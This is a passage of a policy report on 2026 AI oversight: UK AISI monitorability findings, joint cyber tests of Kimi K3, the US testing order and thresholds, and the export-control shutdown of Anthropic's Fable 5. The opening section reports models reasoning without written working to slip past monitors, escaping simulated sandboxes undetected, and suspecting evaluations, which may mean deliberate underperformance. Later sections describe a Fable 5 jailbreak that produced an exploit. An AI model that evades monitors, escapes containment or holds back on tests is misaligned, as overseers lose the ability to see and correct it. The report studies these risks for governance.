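A day after the Zero Energy results, the institute published a report on oversight, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the other system's actions, written reasoning or both, and tries to stop it before it does damage. During its pre-release tests, the institute has been checking the conditions that make this monitoring possible. Many are weakening, some faster than it expected.

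*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model doesn't need to write any.

In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

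The most awkward result for a testing body is that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or do worse on purpose. The Zero Energy result still holds up well because, if the testers have ruled out cheating, taking over a network shows that the model has the skill to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, have had too little computing time, or have held back. Any agreement that clears a model for release because it failed a hacking test therefore relies on weaker evidence.

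Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, are affected more. If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being watched, testers learn little about what it does at other times. They would also need to see its written reasoning, its internal workings and records of how it behaves in use. Developers hold most of this, so governments will have to ask them for more than a copy of the model a few weeks before launch.

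The institute finds that monitoring still works when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But 凤凰网 also reports that the researchers see no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

### Joint tests under two administrations

On 2 April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. AISI lists two joint tests from later that year, both of American models before deployment. The institutes published the results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. The British institute also opened an office in San Francisco to work closely with the Americans.

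Donald Trump returned to office the following month, but the two institutes continued to work together. In July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the main tests used The Last Ones, a British cyber range, and the other was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public benchmark of browser flaws. The institutes compared models using the same statistical method as the US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2.

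| | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never reached the top stage of ExploitBench, which requires a model to run code of its choosing on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so it can attack a small, badly defended network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, read the results as challenging Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models.

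The institutes published their findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before it planned to publish the weights, which was due by 27 July. The US centre had taken a month to publish on GLM-5.2. The faster work meant a narrower test. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the testers could run, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

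GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the US centre's report and 24.4% in the joint report, published less than a week later. The difference may come from the set-up or the computing budget, and it doesn't affect the ranking. But if a treaty set its limit at 23%, the model would be legal by the first measurement and illegal by the second, so an agreement would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

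Both joint tests in 2024 examined American models before release, whereas the 2026 test examined a Chinese model that was already available. The institute's blog lists no joint pre-release test of an American model after o1. The institute has continued to test such models under its own name, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two in the Zero Energy test. Some sharing evidently continues, since the Kimi K3 report uses results from American models with their safeguards switched off. But the report doesn't name those models, and the US centre publishes so little that the public now learns more about the dangers of American AI from the British government than from the American one.

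Other countries have built similar institutes, and Britain has made separate arrangements with France, Canada, Australia and Germany. The institutes also meet in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not among its founding members in November 2024. In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, and a year later it met in Seoul to continue working out best practice.

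### What rivals could copy

Britain and the United States had advantages that no pair of new institutes could create. Their intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s. The two countries also aren't competing to build the best model, because Britain's leading developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google. An American company that gives the British government early access to its models takes a small risk of a leak and almost no risk of helping a foreign competitor.

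Parts of the 2024 agreement depend heavily on trust between Britain and the United States. A copy of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off is a capable hacking tool, and no American government would give one to the Chinese government. Staff exchanges are nearly as sensitive, since a visiting tester sees unreleased models and learns how colleagues get round the models' defences. In an exchange between the United States and China, each side would reasonably suspect the other's visitors of spying. Sharing a detailed finding can also be dangerous if it describes an unfixed security flaw.

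Sharing research requires much less trust. Since April 2024, the British institute has made Inspect, its evaluation software, free for anyone to download, including Chinese laboratories. Published findings can also spread without diplomacy, as when the Chinese summary of the monitoring report appeared within a day.

Much of the Kimi K3 test would also work between rivals. ExploitBench is public, and so are the weights of many Chinese models, so testers in Beijing and Washington could run the same benchmark on the same model and compare results. If their scores differed, they would learn something about each other's methods without exchanging secrets. This would be harder with a leading American model, because Chinese testers could use only the public version, with its safeguards on, and would probably underestimate its capabilities. Sharing a private range such as The Last Ones would also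 require trusting the other government not to let its developers train on it.

### Access without a law

The institute can be criticised for depending on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Its blog lists partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and these are all voluntary, like the American agreements.

In February 2024, before Labour took office, Peter Kyle promised a statutory code that would make companies share their test data with the government and tell it when they planned to build AI systems above a certain level of capability (Bird & Bird, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Kyle became technology secretary that summer. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most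 AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's legislative programme for 2026 contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). The institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It wants to work with industry and with partners such as the US centre on good practice that could later become formal standards.

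Supporters of voluntary access can point out that the institute gets models with their safeguards removed, and that companies use its findings to improve their defences. The institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A law that obliges a company to hand over a model can't easily make its engineers helpful, and a developer that expects punishment for a bad result has a reason to share as little as possible. Britain also has limited leverage, because a company that dislikes its rules could launch elsewhere first.

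This supports voluntary access as a way to learn about models and improve them, but voluntary access is a weaker basis for an agreement with another government. Every system the institute tested still had some way round its safeguards, and the institute could not delay any of their releases. It also hears about a new model only when the developer chooses to mention it, which is the problem Kyle's code would have addressed. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report what they are building and share their test results, while leaving the closer technical work to negotiation.

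## The 2026 US testing order and the problem of setting thresholds

Any duty that begins at a certain level of capability, such as the one in Kyle's proposed code, requires somebody to set that level. The United States gave this job to its security agencies on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. NOTUS reported that Trump had dropped a similar order in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. The earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access to their models, and the signed version asks for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

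### What the order asks of agencies and developers

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to build the classified hacking benchmark and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. It divides the work as follows:

| Agency or official | Part in the order |
|---|---|
| NSA, under the Department of War | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director determines the threshold |
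| Treasury | Helps build both; leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), under Homeland Security | Helps build both; advises on the threshold; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and the threshold |
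| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework |
| Attorney General | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order doesn't require the NSA director to consult NIST about the threshold, so NIST's testing centre has no guaranteed say in setting it. But the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, so for this one danger the order does combine expertise and rank in one agency. This arrangement would work less well for biology, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

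A developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one above the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

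The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and the order sets no date for the public release that follows. Thirty days is the maximum, so a government that needed six weeks would have no right to the extra time. As with the Commerce centre's agreements, a developer can decline to take part without penalty, and the order doesn't define what counts as a model failing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, points out several of these gaps. It warns that the framework could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The order also provided no new money.

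### The August framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with selected companies and told them that the White House would not publish it.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would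 take part. They encouraged companies to hand over a version as close as possible to the planned release. Testing a late version gives a more accurate result but leaves the developer little time to fix anything the testers find.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd from a safety standpoint because testing before release matters most for a model that no one can recall. The exclusion may have more to do with competition. American reviewers cannot delay a Chinese open model, and a review that applied only to American ones would give Chinese developers an advantage. The exclusion also means a developer can easily avoid the framework by publishing its model's weights, although it would then give up much of what it could charge for.

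The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It covers how companies supervise themselves and does not replace the framework.

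The government has probably begun to use the framework. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 27 August the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in the new testing programme but would not say which companies had joined. Protect Democracy (2026), a campaign group that sued four agencies for the framework's text, alleged in its September complaint that new frontier models were already going through the review. This is only a plaintiff's allegation, and neither source identified a model that the government had assessed under the framework.

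### Thresholds of computing power

Before the 2026 order, rules for frontier AI mostly set their thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

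A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, using the formula

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training process then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes two operations plus four, for every parameter and every token.

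Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is nearly ten times the EU's line and 4% below California's. Small changes in the design can move the model across either of them:

| Training run | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
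| 400 billion parameters, 42 trillion tokens | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 40 billion; 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The third model is a "mixture of experts", a common design in which each token passes through only part of the network. N therefore counts only the parameters each token uses, and the total falls by a factor of ten even though the model is as large as before. This model would probably be weaker than the first, but not ten times weaker.

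A government that knows how many chips a data centre holds, and how long they ran, can tell whether the developer's figure for computing power is plausible without seeing the model. For example, if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the first training run would take 30,000 chips about three months. No other kind of threshold allows this check, which makes computing power attractive for an agreement between rivals.

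Computing power is a poor measure of danger, and a worse one every year. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will rise tenfold in under two years, and the computing power they use will grow at least as fast if chips get cheaper. A threshold that only two or three models exceeded when lawmakers set it will soon cover dozens of ordinary ones. Meanwhile, developers are learning to get the same ability from less computing power, so some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Raising it would exempt many of the ordinary models but also more of the dangerous ones.

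Companies can also deliberately stay under the threshold. The developer in the example could stop at 40 trillion tokens. It could train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the computing. Or it could start from weights another company published and count only its own additional training. California's law partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model. The first model in the table would therefore cross the threshold if its refinement took more than 4 × 10^24 operations. But a count of training operations excludes the computing a model uses while working on a task.

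### Thresholds of capability and harm

Executive Order 14409 uses a direct measure of hacking ability to decide which models to review. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a sounder basis than Biden's order used. A model that can hack a bank would qualify for review even if it is small, and size alone would not qualify a model.

Far fewer people can measure a model's capability than can count chips, because the tester needs access to the model and enough skill to get its best performance. In practice, only the developers, the American and British testing institutes, the NSA and a few private or academic groups can do it. A company planning its next model also can't use a capability test to find out whether that model will be covered, because there is nothing to test yet.

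Capability thresholds go out of date for different reasons. The test can become too easy, as happened to the British range The Last Ones. Defences also change. If software companies use a model to find and remove a certain type of flaw, the model's ability to find such flaws is less dangerous a year later. The reported wording of the August framework creates another problem because "state-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models. A dangerous model could drop out of the definition when a better one appears, without becoming any safer.

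A developer that wants to keep a model below a capability threshold can submit an early version and improve it after the test. It can also withhold tools that would help the model, or give it too little computing time.

Regulators care about computing power and capability because of the harm they could lead to, and some laws refer to that harm directly. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This kind of threshold should need little updating, since 50 deaths will be as serious in ten years as they are now.

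Somebody has to predict the losses from a model before its release, without the counts that hospitals, insurers and investigators can make after an accident. For hacking, a simple estimate multiplies the number of attacks by how much the model raises each attack's chance of success, and by the damage from a successful attack. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The model then adds 20 successful attacks and $100 million of damage a year. But if each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the added damage could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion a year. Two governments making honest estimates could easily disagree about whether the same model exceeds a $1 billion threshold.

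A threshold based on harm is also the easiest to dispute. A developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, or that ten losses of $200 million each were separate incidents. It can also avoid studying a danger, which makes it less likely to find that the danger was foreseeable.

The three kinds of threshold work best in sequence. A low computing threshold can decide which developers must report to the government, because it is easy to apply and available early. A capability test then identifies which of their models are dangerous, and an estimate of harm helps officials decide how strictly to treat those models. The American order includes a capability test but no computing threshold that requires developers to report. The government waits for developers to come forward, so it may never hear about a dangerous model whose developer didn't think to do so.

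### Secret and public thresholds

The order classifies both the benchmark and the threshold. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, and publishing the questions could expose flaws that nobody has fixed. Criminals could also use a public list of covered models to decide which ones to steal or misuse.

These reasons apply less well to the threshold itself. Britain's institute publicly describes its hacking ranges and names the models that completed them, but keeps the ranges themselves private. Criminals can already learn from those reports which models hack best. The NSA has more to hide, because its benchmark may draw on methods that only it knows. It could still describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the tasks secret.

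The case for hiding the framework is weaker still, because the framework deals mainly with procedure, such as confidentiality, security and who gets early access, and the order doesn't classify it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Developers who haven't seen the framework may not opt in to the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in August much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds, which models they covered or who the trusted partners were. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models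 are secret* (2026). Many smaller developers would probably fall outside the framework anyway, so the disadvantage may be modest for now, but growing companies can't plan for thresholds they don't know.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders can see neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind a result. Members of Congress can hear classified information in closed session, but they would struggle to debate in public whether the threshold is too high, or to write it into law.

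Foreign governments are worse off. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. It evidently hasn't stopped all such sharing, since the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its November release. China has no such access, so an agreement with Beijing would need a public benchmark, refreshed often enough that developers can't train for it. The NSA could keep a separate secret threshold for American use.

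The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, accepts the secrecy but wants someone to check the NSA's work. Just after mentioning the threshold, the order says that the NSA director makes "such a determination", but it doesn't specify who rules on an individual model. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this to mean that the director both sets the threshold and rules on each model. It argues that if the same agency sets and applies a standard, nobody outside it is there to catch its errors. The order also has no criteria for trusted partners, so a company cannot tell whether it qualifies or why it was turned down.

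The federation proposes that the Department of War appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts keep them financially independent of developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

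This would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a test that a model failed because of a broken set-up. It would do less to counter political pressure, because the centres depend on contracts from the department that contains the NSA. It would also use up some of the 30 days, which the federation acknowledges but considers manageable. Publishing the criteria for partners is the easier reform, since it would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

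### From voluntary review to licensing

Industry complaints about overregulation helped to stop the May draft, and many in the industry fear that the signed order will grow into a licensing system. The law firm Skadden told its clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". Once the government has a benchmark, a threshold and a review period, a short law could make them compulsory.

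The government began putting pressure on developers before the framework was in place. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls were aimed at foreigners, but the public lost access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Hours afterwards, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 8 July, the press reported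 that OpenAI had the government's approval for a broad launch.

Critics on both sides of American politics see the order as coercive. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as a de facto licensing regime that companies cannot refuse. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center worries that an administration could secretly delay a company it dislikes or give its political friends early access to a powerful model.

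The administration can answer that the order itself compels nobody. OpenAI got the go-ahead for its broad launch after 12 days, fewer than the 30 the framework allows. There was also a real danger, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a request isn't voluntary if the company expects punishment for refusing, even if the delay is short. The two cases can't show how the government treats a company that refuses a review, because neither company is known to have refused one. Both cases also came from a single month, before the framework existed.

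The order's clause on licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but it does not forbid the government to use powers it already has, which another clause expressly preserves. The June export controls therefore didn't break the order's terms, although the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. The courts may protect developers better. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. But a judge can rule only if somebody sues, and a company that wants its next model released on time has reason to cooperate instead.

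The June events still show foreign governments that Washington can hold back an American model when it wants to, which is not apparent from the order's text. But no known threshold triggered either intervention, so Chinese officials could not have predicted the interventions or used them to judge whether the United States was keeping a promise. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such a law would let American negotiators promise more than a request to the developer, and Chinese officials could read its terms themselves.

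## Who decides in Washington

In June 2026 the US government used export law, which the Commerce Department administers, to hold back Anthropic's models. Commerce could legally act alone, but the president, the Treasury secretary, the NSA and several White House offices were also involved, and more agencies had to agree before the restrictions ended. In the autumn Trump added a safety pact with leading developers and a coordinating body under the director of national intelligence.

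### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, which went on general sale, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. It had insisted on contract terms that would stop the Pentagon from using its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes another quarrel, over the earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency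 export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

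The two sides disagree about what happened next. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before the government gave it a 90-minute deadline.

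Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction. When Amodei called to say that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

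The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios reported that other agencies had cleared it by the next day, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day later.

### The evidence for the order

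Lutnick's letter didn't explain what made the models dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tried the same thing on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model tested could write the exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could have got from a Chinese model.

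Anthropic had an incentive to play down the jailbreak, though, and its tests show only that these particular results were ordinary, not how far a skilled attacker could have taken the same method with a stronger model. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". More than 80 cybersecurity executives disagreed in an open letter, calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

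It is also unclear what the government tested before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it followed from the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the department's testing centre does such work, S&P Global (2026) reported. The centre would have had about a day to examine the jailbreak between Jassy's call and the letter. Kessler may instead have meant earlier work, since Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The centre has published no assessment that would show which he meant.

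The centre's later actions make the order harder to explain. An unnamed official told Axios that the centre and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Yet Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

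Both judgements could be sincere, because the government had no stated standard for how strong safeguards must be. The industry also has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, though Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on added ability, because weaker models could match the results, but fairly high on ease, because the request was simple. Officials would still have to decide which score mattered more, but with the scale they could explain their decision to the company and apply the same reasoning to the next model.

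### How export law reached an online service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for certain goods, software and technology. BIS sets the details in the Export Administration Regulations. New rules usually go through public notice and comment, but Lutnick used a faster tool, an "is informed" letter. This tells a single company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

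If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". An order restricting exports can therefore apply to sharing technology with a Canadian engineer working in California. The rule doesn't cover permanent residents.

Technology controls are hard to apply to the use of Fable 5 because its users never receive the model. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the weights the clearest case of controlled technology. But a control on weights alone would affect only the employees who handle them, and might have kept foreign researchers from repairing the safeguards that worried the government.

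A model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use something that is already controlled, such as hacking tools. On that theory, Commerce could try to restrict certain kinds of answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model and named no controlled item that the model's answers would help someone make.

To stop ordinary use, Commerce had to treat access as an export. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that access was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

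Commerce's best argument is probably that ordinary access to Fable 5 lets a rival obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with older software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version programmers write, can be a deemed export, but giving them the object code, the version computers run, is not, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation would not turn access into an export.

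The provisions Lutnick cited are also an awkward basis for his order. One concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. The State, War and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

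A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had little left to stop. A longer ban might well have failed in court, but Anthropic had complied with this one in under five hours.

### Users, allies and the terms of release

Businesses whose software switched automatically to the newest model were especially exposed. Even an American company with no foreign staff could lose service. Most businesses could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which stayed online. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had no equally good replacement.

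Foreign partners waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. The 26 June exemption restored it to a set of American organisations, but when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. Allied countries had lost a defensive tool because of a dispute between Washington and an American company. Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed foreign governments and companies to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off.

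A narrower ban would have been hard to enforce. Officials can trace physical exports by serial number and inspect the places where they end up. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that an online model has no serial number and no destination to inspect, that users can disguise their location, and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

To end the dispute, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. It also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing. The underfunded testing centre badly needs this help. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's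 letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

In July Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress what could happen to a developer that ignored the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This is stronger evidence of coercion than the critics had in June, because Kessler himself linked the review to BIS's powers.

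The order was not based on any known threshold, so Anthropic could not have foreseen the ban or known what would persuade officials to lift it. GPT-5.5, which reportedly produced the same results, faced no controls. Commerce could impose the order without the other agencies' consent, but several of them had to be satisfied before it ended. This arrangement lets the government stop a dangerous model quickly but makes mistakes harder to correct.

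### The September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary pact that six of them signed. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The pact provides for audits, but an audit that finds a serious problem will be of little use to the government if only the company's board sees the result. The pact has an advantage over Lutnick's letter because it applies to several developers at once.

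On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had gone before the Senate for confirmation as intelligence director only in July. The force is to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

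A month later the White House said that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks became co-chair of that council in March. He had also kept the June order's framework voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

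The White House statement, as the Associated Press reported it, included no members, powers or deadlines for the force. Clayton's existing job doesn't give him the missing powers. A director of national intelligence oversees the work of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but the NSA is part of the Department of War, and Commerce runs export controls. Clayton can call the agencies together and present secret evidence, but he can overrule Lutnick or Bessent only if Trump backs him.

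### Six claims to lead

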